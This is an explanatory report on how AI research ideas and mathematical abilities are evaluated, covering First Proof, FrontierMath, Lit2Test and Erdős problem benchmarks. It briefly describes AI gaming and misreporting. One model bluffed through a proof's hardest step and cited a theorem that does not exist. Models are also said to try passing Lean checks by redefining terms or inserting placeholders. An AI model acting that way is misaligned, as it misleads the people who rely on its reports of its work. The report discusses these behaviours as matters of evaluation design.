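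| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas also had higher final scores on all four, but none of these differences is significant when each idea counts as one data point. The study therefore gives good evidence that the reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas led to better research. Neither group scored well. An overall score of 4 on the reviewers' scale means rejection from a major conference.

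Reviewers of the written ideas had to guess whether a method would work, and some said their score assumed it would. Once there were results, almost every reviewer took them into account. One AI idea, called Empathetic Cascading Networks, was not much better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also began to notice missing comparisons with older methods, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements, which they had seldom mentioned when they had only the proposal.

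Reviewers gave some proposals credit for experiments that were never run. One AI proposal about cultural role-play included plans for ratings by native speakers, which an early reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made the same substitution in six of the AI projects and none of the human ones. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, scores for the AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist.

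The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because running an experiment can't make an idea less new. Reviewers of the finished projects spent longer on each one, about 52 minutes, which may have helped them find similar work. A disappointing result may also have made the idea seem more ordinary.

### What 43 short projects leave uncertain

An idea's score on paper barely predicted its score after execution. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. For the excitement of AI ideas it was −0.32, so if anything, the proposals rated more exciting tended to score lower after execution. But with 24 ideas, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. The scores on paper were also averages of only a few reviews that barely agreed, which pushes any correlation towards zero. Reviews of written proposals could still have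 modest predictive value that a study of this size would miss.

How far the AI ideas' scores fell is also uncertain, because the ideas that researchers carried out were not quite typical. Reviewers had given these 24 AI ideas an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas had started at 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas. If both groups had started at the full averages and ended with the same final scores, the AI ideas would have lost about 1.1 points more than the human ideas, instead of 1.8. Perhaps a third or more of the 1.8-point gap therefore comes from chance in which ideas were selected.

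Differences in effort are a less likely explanation. People carrying out AI ideas worked for 94 hours on average and those carrying out human ideas for 113, but reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and their projects about equally faithful to the original proposals. Of the 66 people who began, 23 did not finish. Si and colleagues say that one stopped because the idea was vague and the rest for personal reasons.

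A bigger limitation is that research teams usually change a method when its first version fails, and some ideas are good because they lead to something better. Rules that forbid such changes make the comparison fair, but they test the idea as written and not its value as a starting point. The study also left out ideas that need new data or long training runs, and its AI ideas came from a 2024 model.

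Work in economics suggests that weak ideas and weak execution can both hold AI research back. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated papers with human ones and attributes 29% of the difference in quality to execution and the rest to ideas. Those shares match the relative sizes of the gaps in execution (0.90 standard deviations) and ideas (2.23), so they depend on how much each quality varies between papers and are not exact measures of cause.

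### The cost of finding out

The Stanford studies' payment rates show why so few evaluators carry out the ideas they test. In the first study, each review cost $25, and 298 reviews covered 130 different ideas, or about 2.3 per idea. Judging an idea on paper therefore cost about $57, on top of the $300 each human writer received for producing one.

In the second study, participants earned $20 an hour and a $600 bonus for finishing. At 103 hours, that comes to $2,660 per idea. About 4.2 reviews per project, at $50 each, add $210. The total is roughly $2,870 before computing costs, or 50 times the cost of judging the idea on paper. Carrying out all 130 ideas would have cost over $370,000.

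A developer might still get more for its money from the expensive test, carrying out the ideas. Reviews of written proposals are cheap enough to collect by the hundred, but extra reviews only measure reviewers' opinions more precisely. If those opinions hardly predict how the projects turn out, collecting more of them won't help.

### Using experiments to improve ideas

Language models can now do some of the execution themselves. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns the score. They used it on two problems: improving a method for training a small model to do mathematics, and training a small language model to a set standard in less time.

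The first way of using the scores was evolutionary search. A model proposed a batch of 50 or 80 ideas and was given their scores. Half of the next batch combined ideas that had beaten the starting method, and the other half were different ideas. The share of combinations grew in later rounds. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4% and cut training time on the other problem from 35.9 minutes to 19.7.

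The search's best score on the mathematics problem, 69.4%, roughly tied with the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford course. It was also the best of hundreds of attempts scored on the same questions, so some of it was probably luck. On training time, the best human solution took 2.1 minutes, much faster than the search's best. With GPT-5, the search did much better than generating the same number of ideas without feedback, so feedback clearly helped. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early.

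The second approach was reinforcement learning, with each idea's experimental score as the reward. This raised the average accuracy of one model's ideas on the mathematics problem from 25.3% to 34.3%, but its best ideas did not improve. Ideas whose code failed received no reward, and ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, so the model learned to propose safer ideas. On the training-time problem, two simple changes accounted for 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 near the end. A higher average is a poor sign of progress here, because a scientist usually needs one excellent idea more than many adequate ones.

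Automated execution also works only when a program can measure success in a short run. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas also work on larger models or other data.

### Saying in advance what would prove an idea wrong

Even when an experiment costs too much to run, a proposal can specify it properly. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Lit2Test, a benchmark based on this principle. Each question gives a model four related machine-learning papers that leave something unresolved. In one set, a paper reports that a model makes up fewer facts when it retrieves passages before reasoning about them, while another argues that simply retrieving more text is enough.

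The model has to fill in six fields:

- the gap or conflict in the papers
- a hypothesis about it
- the smallest experiment that could test the hypothesis
- the one measurement that would decide the matter
- the result that would support the hypothesis
- the result that would prove it wrong

There are 200 of these sets, which Wang and colleagues call neighbourhoods, and no paper appears in more than one. Lit2Test has no answer key, unlike the tests that compare ideas with later papers, so a good proposal is not scored lower if nobody pursues it.

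GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote one proposal per neighbourhood, which made six pairs per neighbourhood and 1,200 in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each pair in both orders, with the model names hidden. It picked the same winner both times in 950 pairs, and only these counted towards the ranking. GPT-5.2 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A second AI judge produced the same order. The gap between the top two models and the bottom two is large enough that it would have remained even if the lower-ranked model had won all 250 pairs with inconsistent verdicts, though first and second would have swapped places, as would third and fourth.

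The models differed mainly in whether they proposed a small, practical experiment and a measurement that could settle the question. They differed little on the benchmark's central requirement, falsifiability (how clearly a result could prove the hypothesis wrong). The judge saw a difference in falsifiability in only 33 of 180 detailed judgements. It did take falsifiability into account, because when Wang and colleagues deliberately spoiled the falsifiability field in 20 proposals, it preferred the intact version every time. Apparently all four models can name a result that would count against their idea when a form requires it.

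Small experiments mattered partly because the judge was instructed to reward a minimal, decisive test and to penalise large, unfocused programmes. An ambitious idea that needs a year of work would probably score badly, whatever its merits.

Human support for the verdicts is limited. Three computer science undergraduates compared a sample of the pairs. Among 60 pairs on which the AI judge had been consistent, they reached a clear majority on 39, and that majority matched the judge's verdict on 34. Their agreement with each other was low (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

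Lit2Test requires some of the things that reviewers in the Stanford study missed until they saw results, such as a suitable metric and a proper comparison. A judge still has to decide whether the gap is real, whether the experiment would isolate the proposed cause, and which of two clear tests is the better next step, since even a trivial hypothesis can have a flawless test. Because nobody runs the experiments, a good score can't show that an idea works. Empathetic Cascading Networks could have stated beforehand that matching a basic empathy prompt would count as failure, but someone still had to run the experiment to find out that its method came close to failing by that standard.

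## Proving results that mathematicians have kept unpublished

Experts can check a mathematical proof by reading it, without running an experiment, and a correct proof settles the question. The hard part is finding suitable problems. A published solution may be in a model's training data, and failure on an unsolved problem is hard to interpret because there may be no proof that anyone could find.

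The First Proof project avoids both difficulties by using results that mathematicians have proved in their own research but not yet published. Each problem therefore has a known solution that no model can have memorised. A news report in Nature described the project's second round as the first test to combine research-level problems, absence from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

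### From an open trial to a controlled test

The first batch, in February 2026, was informal. The organisers posted ten problems from their own research, gave the public a week to try them with any AI system, and then released the solutions. They did not grade the entries or check how much people had helped the AI, so a correct proof did not show what the AI had contributed.

For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran all the tests themselves. They asked mathematicians in many fields for problems that need a nonstandard insight and have a proof of at most eight pages. Contributors wrote out the full proof, which another expert checked. They kept the problem away from AI systems unless the provider had agreed to store nothing, and promised not to work for AI companies between March and September. Before the tests, they recorded what was new in their argument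 and how hard the problem was.

In late April, the contributors tried their problems on several leading models, including versions of ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. They wanted to remove problems that a standard method or a closely related published proof would settle. Gilbert writes in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidate problems. The organisers dropped one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model's search found a paper that quickly led to the answer. None of the screening models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.

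The test included four systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, check and revise its work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had up to 24 hours and no human input. ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because of repeated server errors at OpenAI, so the test produced 39 solutions.

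About 30 specialists met at Harvard in June to referee the AI systems' solutions. They saw random animal names in place of the systems' names, and two or three referees read each solution. The editors gave each solution one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as passes. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust an expert to fix it and would not need to see the correction. A correct proof that referees could follow always passed, even if its writing or citations were poor.

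*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the First Proof referees' individual recommendations. For 38 of the 39 solutions, all the referees agreed on whether the solution should pass. By contrast, reviewers of grant proposals often barely agree. The First Proof referees worked in the same place and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their opinions were not fully independent. Still, experts evidently agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than on whether a plan is promising.

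### What the four systems could prove

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. ProofCouncil passed six, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five each, and Momus passed one. The Momus team reported that technical faults had corrupted its run. The table compares the systems' results with the time people needed, where the contributors gave a figure.

| Problem's field | Time people needed | Systems that passed |
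|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Discrete geometry | About 4 years, on and off, for an earlier version | 3 of 4 |
| Discrete probability | – | 1 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | 2 weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |
| Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Matroids and tropical geometry | – | 0 of 4 |
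| Algebraic combinatorics | – | 3 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | 2 to 3 weeks (estimate for a strong PhD student) | 0 of 4 |

The time mathematicians had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the AI systems could solve it. Two mathematicians had spent months on the lattice problem, but two systems solved it with essentially flawless proofs, one of them for $11. No system made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem, which had taken its contributor, Larry Guth, about two weeks of part-time work.

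Some of the proofs were original. The problem on stochastic equations was to determine whether a certain randomly disturbed heat equation can have more than one stable long-run distribution. Three mathematicians had shown that it can't. ProofCouncil proved the same result with a different argument and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. The systems also found new arguments for the problems in discrete probability and algebraic combinatorics.

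An answer could pass without fully solving the problem. The probability problem asks for which values of p a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. The contributors had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that a full answer would be extremely hard. ProofCouncil passed by proving it for p = 1/k for every whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6.

Other passes depended heavily on published work. Richard Schwartz had proved in a 2025 paper that a flat strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band. For First Proof, he restated the problem for a different class of maps, so that a system would have to find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate its argument. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. All three systems that solved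 the problem translated his argument. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness reused his labels T, B, D and H, but neither cited his paper.

Journal referees would probably have treated this as plagiarism, but both solutions passed under First Proof's rules. The case also shows a limit of using unpublished problems. A model cannot memorise a solution that has been kept secret, but it may still have learned a closely related one. Abouzaid and colleagues found that systems tended to do best when a problem resembled results already in the literature.

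The failed solutions often had a gap at the hardest step. On the problem about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote at length about the easy steps and covered the crucial one in a vague paragraph with irrelevant citations. On Guth's problem, it cited an earlier paper by Guth for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. OpenAI's prompt instructed the model not to stop until it had a complete proof, which may have encouraged bluffing. ProofCouncil used the same underlying model but made clear that its attempt at Guth's problem was incomplete.

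### What screening does to the score

Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported the best result, six or seven out of ten, as a school grade. But the organisers had chosen problems that several leading models had already failed to solve, so the score does not estimate the share of research problems that AI can solve. The systems would probably have done better on an unscreened sample. However, the screening removed only two of about 20 candidates, so the organisers' request for problems that need a nonstandard insight may have affected the score more.

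Screening also affects comparisons between models. The ten problems were selected so that every model in the screen had already failed on all of them. Those models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind Momus, but not ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because OpenAI did not offer it on terms that kept the problems secret. Momus may therefore have been at a disadvantage even without its technical faults. The other systems had a smaller disadvantage of the same kind, since weaker versions of ChatGPT 5.5 were screened.

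A model used to screen problems can also appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose it has a 30% chance of solving each of 20 candidate problems on any attempt. If it tries each problem once and the ones it solves are removed, about 14 will remain, and its score on those will be zero. If the same model tries those 14 again, it will solve about four, raising its score from 0% to about 30%.

Screening can hide progress over a series of tests. If evaluators screen each new batch of problems against the latest models, each batch will be harder for AI than the last, and a constant score could mean that the models have improved as fast as the problems have become harder.

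### The third batch

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) used ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. About 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. Blank answers and results acknowledged as partial scored zero.

Negative marks are meant to discourage bluffing. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof that has probability p of being correct earns

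p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, so a system should submit only if p is above one half. Anthropic's harness, Siege, declined to answer five of the problems and solved three of the other five. But the headline result is the number of problems solved, and by that count an honest blank is worth no more than a wrong proof.

ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra as its main model, solved nine problems, and Astra alone solved seven. MerLean, another harness that used Astra, solved only four, so a harness does not always help. Humanize used Kimi K3, a Moonshot model that anyone can download, and solved none. According to First Proof (2026), every problem had at least one correct solution, and ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. ProofCouncil passed six in June, so its gain is two only if the problem it lost to server errors that month counts as solved.

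Ten problems are too few to establish an improvement of this size. For OpenAI's model, the standard error of the difference between five and seven out of ten is about 21 percentage points, slightly more than the difference itself. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

The fall in cost is clearer. Astra's answers to all ten problems cost $36, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, but its run cost $1,888, which is over $900 extra for each additional problem. Citations had also improved, but referees found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

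First Proof problems are most informative before their solutions are published. In September 2026, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested its own harness, Ansatz, on the second batch. Ansatz solved nine of the ten problems in full, including Guth's, which took a second run and an intervention by the operator. Web access was turned off, but the human solutions had been public for three months, and turning off the web does not remove what a model has learned in training. A language model, rather than human referees, compared the results with the published answers.

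The same study shows why a system's checks on its own work should be treated with caution. In one version of the harness, the AI workers reviewed their own intermediate results and rejected only 3 of 831. A separate AI verifier then examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. Self-review therefore missed many faults, though the 206 results were not a random sample, so the error rate among all accepted results could differ.

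### FrontierMath and its faulty answers

Abouzaid told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, avoids this work by requiring only a final answer, which is scored automatically. Its four regular tiers, which are separate from its sets of open problems, range from undergraduate mathematics to research-level problems in Tier 4. A model can reason and run code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula.

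Grading only the final answer restricts the questions an evaluator can ask. First Proof's topology problem is to determine whether a certain space is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. A random guess would be right half the time. Other First Proof problems state the result and require a proof, so they have no final answer to check. When the answer is a number, a model can find it by noticing a pattern that it can't prove.

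Scores on Tier 4 rose fast. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored under 10%. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98%.

Between those dates, Epoch AI discovered that much of the benchmark was faulty. In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

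In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, even a perfect mathematician could have scored no more than 62%. The corrections may account for some of the rise in scores, but they can't account for most of it. Opus 4.5 scored under 10%, so it was credited with at most four correct answers. Even if it had solved all 19 faulty problems without receiving credit, its true score would have been at most 23 out of 50, or 46%.

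Errors in an answer key matter most for models near the top of the scale. Suppose the key is wrong for 5 of 100 problems, and a model is marked wrong on all 5. If the model solves half of the other 95, it fails 47.5 of them, and the key accounts for about 10% of its apparent failures. If it solves 98% of them, it fails only 1.9, and the key accounts for 72%.

The gap between models shrinks a little more if the faulty problems are also the hardest. Suppose one model can solve the 60 easiest problems and another can solve the 98 easiest. The weaker model still scores 60, because it would have failed the faulty problems anyway. The stronger model loses credit for the three faulty problems it can solve, so its score drops to 95 and its lead from 38 points to 35. Errors in hard problems are also more likely to remain uncorrected, because few people can check the answers. In the old FrontierMath,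 errors were about as common in Tier 4 (38%) as in the easier tiers (43%), but Epoch AI had to remove 14% of the Tier 4 problems, compared with under 2% of the others.

Astra's 98% score means it missed one problem, whether OpenAI used all 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4 or only the 41 private ones. A single remaining error in the answer key could explain that miss, so Tier 4 can no longer show whether a later model is better.

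The high score is also good evidence that the corrected key is mostly right, since a model that solves a problem properly will seldom match a wrong answer. That argument fails if the model has learned the key. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and can see the solutions to all but 50 of them. This access does not show that OpenAI trained Astra on them.

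First Proof is a useful check because its problems were secret. Astra solved seven of the ten, which confirms that it can do research-level mathematics but is well below 98%. A model with a 98% chance of solving each problem would solve seven or fewer out of ten less than once in a thousand tests. Some of the gap may be due to differences in the problems' difficulty, but complete proofs are probably also harder for Astra than final answers.

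### Proof and discovery

In both tests, a person has already chosen the question and defined the terms. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving results. They quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré: "It is by logic that we prove, but by intuition that we discover." They acknowledge that they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions and frameworks.

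Finding a proof also takes intuition, so Poincaré's distinction does not describe First Proof perfectly. The contributors' main insight on the probability problem was its connection to a 1980s conjecture about sets of numbers, on which other mathematicians had already made progress. None of the four systems noticed this connection. A test of proof can therefore measure intuition about how to solve a problem, but not about which questions to ask.

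Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed the topology problem, wrote that the novelty lay in the definition of the space, and that the space's properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood the definition. All four AI systems passed, but the problem included this definition, so they did not have to come up with the novel part themselves.

Four of the ten problems in the second batch stated the result to be proved, which gave the systems a hint. Mathematicians usually have to decide what they believe is true before they try to prove it, and they can lose a lot of time if they choose wrong. Sarkar and his co-authors spent two or three hours trying to prove a false statement about their space before they looked for a counterexample. On two other problems, which did not state the answer, Momus tried to prove the wrong one.

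Conjectures are hard to score because a true conjecture is not necessarily a good one. A program could generate true statements about whole numbers indefinitely, and nearly all would be dull. The value of a good conjecture may become clear only years later, through the work it inspires, and even a false one can lead to useful work. Definitions are even harder to score because they are neither true nor false.

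An evaluator could give a model the literature up to a given date and check whether it produces a definition that mathematicians later adopted, much as IdeaForecastBench does with research ideas. But a different definition would receive no credit, even if it might have served just as well. Experts could instead rate how interesting conjectures are, but they would be judging promise and would be unlikely to agree on as many as 38 of 39 cases.

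## Solving open problems in mathematics

An open problem, one that nobody has solved, seems to be the ideal test of mathematical creativity. A model cannot have memorised the solution, because none exists yet, and a correct solution is new to the world, which meets Boden's stricter standard for a creative idea. The solution is also valuable in itself, whereas a proof of a First Proof problem shows what a system can do but gives mathematicians a result they already knew.

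A problem can look open only because nobody has searched the literature properly. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price announced on Christmas morning in 2025 that GPT-5.2 had solved a problem about sums of integers. The problem came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed well over a thousand problems before his death in 1996. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that an AI search through 700 supposedly open Erdős problems had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

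Even when a solution really is new, someone has to check an answer that nobody has seen before.

### Problems that a program can check

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems had 50 problems by the end of July 2026, each with its own verifier. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and a board of three mathematicians judged whether they were interesting enough. At the lowest of the four levels of importance, a problem must be at least ten years old and two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution to a problem at the highest level would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

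One problem in the collection is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid with 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows match in exactly half of their columns. A program can quickly check all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill the grid, so no program could try them all. For every problem in the collection, finding an answer is similarly much harder than checking one.

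Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that some verifiers accept strong evidence instead of proof. For example, experts believe that factoring certain very large numbers within a set time would require a general breakthrough. A system that factored them in time would almost certainly have found something interesting, even though a few examples don't prove a general result.

The need for a verifier excludes most of mathematics. A program can check an object that someone has found, but it usually can't check a claim that no such object exists. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, board member Dan Romik points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, would fit the format but a proof would not.

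Some of the problems probably have no answer that can pass, because the required object doesn't exist or is too large for the verifier to handle. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this is true of 10% to 40% of the problems. A perfect system might therefore solve only 30 to 45 of the 50, and nobody could tell that it had solved every problem that can be solved.

Epoch AI tries each problem four times with each model it tests. It retires a problem once someone has solved it, so it does not publish percentage scores, and later models are not tested on that problem. The benchmark is therefore better for recording discoveries than for comparing models. According to a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, AI had solved three of the 50 problems by August 2026, mostly less interesting ones.

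### Removed problems and disputed credit

Epoch AI removed five problems between March and September 2026. It removed two in July because it decided that their verifiers were too likely to reject correct solutions. One asked for a surface with many singular points (places where it is not smooth), and the other for a method of recognising a certain class of knots. In September, it removed another because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check.

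Epoch AI removed the other two because they were not important enough. One was about hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch AI removed the second in March, when it concluded that no solution would be worth publishing in its own right. That problem's page describes an AI-generated solution. Such a judgement is risky after a success, because a problem may look easier or less interesting once a machine has solved it. If evaluators remove problems for that reason, the benchmark will understate what AI has achieved.

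Deciding whether people or AI should get credit for a solution has been harder than establishing that the solution is correct. In August, a team using AI solved an open problem by finding a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of the Mathieu group M₂₃. One author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Another wrote that people had clearly made some of the most important decisions. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans, because at the time it credited AI only if the core ideas were unambiguously the AI's. A day later, it provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, based on a report that credited three people and Anthropic's Claude.

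In September, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. Epoch AI suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis needs only two categories. A case like M₂₃ could therefore move from the human total to the AI total without any new evidence about how it was solved.

These decisions rely heavily on what authors say about their own work, and authors' disclosure habits are changing fast. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

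### Erdős problems with formal proofs

A second benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), avoids custom verifiers by requiring a formal proof. It contains 68 conjectures written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems and also sits on the board of Open Problems, selected the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. Any solution had to be publishable in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

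A model can prove either the conjecture or its negation, so it can solve a problem even if the conjecture is false. The choice of problems is less restricted than in Open Problems because Lean can express general statements as well as questions about particular objects.

Models sometimes try to pass a check without proving the conjecture. A model could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true, prove a slightly different statement, or insert Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A separate program called Comparator therefore compares the submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture and everything it depends on. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof in an environment the model can't access.

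Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

Two successes are a small basis for a comparison. The 95% Wilson interval for Astra's score runs from about 1% to 10%. However, Adamczewski and Bloom made extra attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, which show that its two successes were not luck. The table lists every problem Astra solved in any attempt.

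| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring networks | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

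Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, while the other models all failed on both. A single low-cost attempt can miss a problem that a model sometimes solves, as problems 548 and 571 show. But more spending brought diminishing returns. Astra's benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000 for five solved problems, or $44,000 each. The larger sum includes 172 failed attempts on 56 other problems.

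### Arguments that never reach Lean

A model can find a correct argument and still score zero if it fails to translate the argument into Lean. A proof on paper can cite a known theorem in one line. If Lean's library doesn't contain the theorem, the model has to prove it from more basic facts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

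A $300 limit has to cover both finding an argument and formalising it. The other 66 of Astra's attempts ended without a verified proof, so the score does not distinguish problems where it had no useful idea from problems where it reached the limit while formalising one. Bloom says that in many areas formalising an argument is much harder than finding a path that seems to work. This is one reason he also supports Open Problems, where a model can submit an object without explaining how it found it.

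The 3% score soon understated what AI could do. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many from a single OpenAI release that month. The 17 include the five that Astra solved for Epoch AI. Only solutions from official benchmark runs count towards a model's score.

Published solutions make later scores harder to compare because future models may learn them in training. Epoch AI can remove the solved problems and compare every model on the remaining 51. But those will tend to be the hardest, so a better model could get a lower percentage on them than Astra got on the full set.

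### Announced successes and missing denominators

The mathematician Terence Tao objected in a 2026 lecture that most evidence of AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled tests. In Adamczewski and Bloom's summary of his argument, companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The companies often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost. Outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians steered the search, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody was comparing different models on the same problems.

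In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution.

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, did include the number of problems tried. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published solutions or partial progress on 372 of them, or 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions by OpenAI's count, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those tried. About 42% of the 372 came with complete Lean proofs, or 3.9% of those tried. All three rates are correct, and calculating any of them requires the number of problems tried as well as the published results.

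The denominator also allows a rough estimate of cost. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent between $1,700 and $17,000 per full solution. This range includes the $10,000 that Astra's solutions cost in Epoch AI's test, although the model and the problems were different. Failed searches may well run longer than successful ones, so the true figure could be higher.

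The release addressed Tao's other objections less fully. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI said almost every result came from one AI agent and one prompt, which would leave little room for human steering. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. Leech and colleagues add that the most celebrated result, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure.

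A success rate depends on who chose the problems, even when researchers report every attempt. In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its system had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems. The 353 were all the statements that volunteers had already translated into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine solved statements belonged to seven problems, and that the system had unambiguously settled only four of those.

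Problems that mathematicians already cared about are a better measure of progress. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. The count includes problems that people solved with AI's help, so it measures AI's effect on mathematics rather than the ability of any one system.

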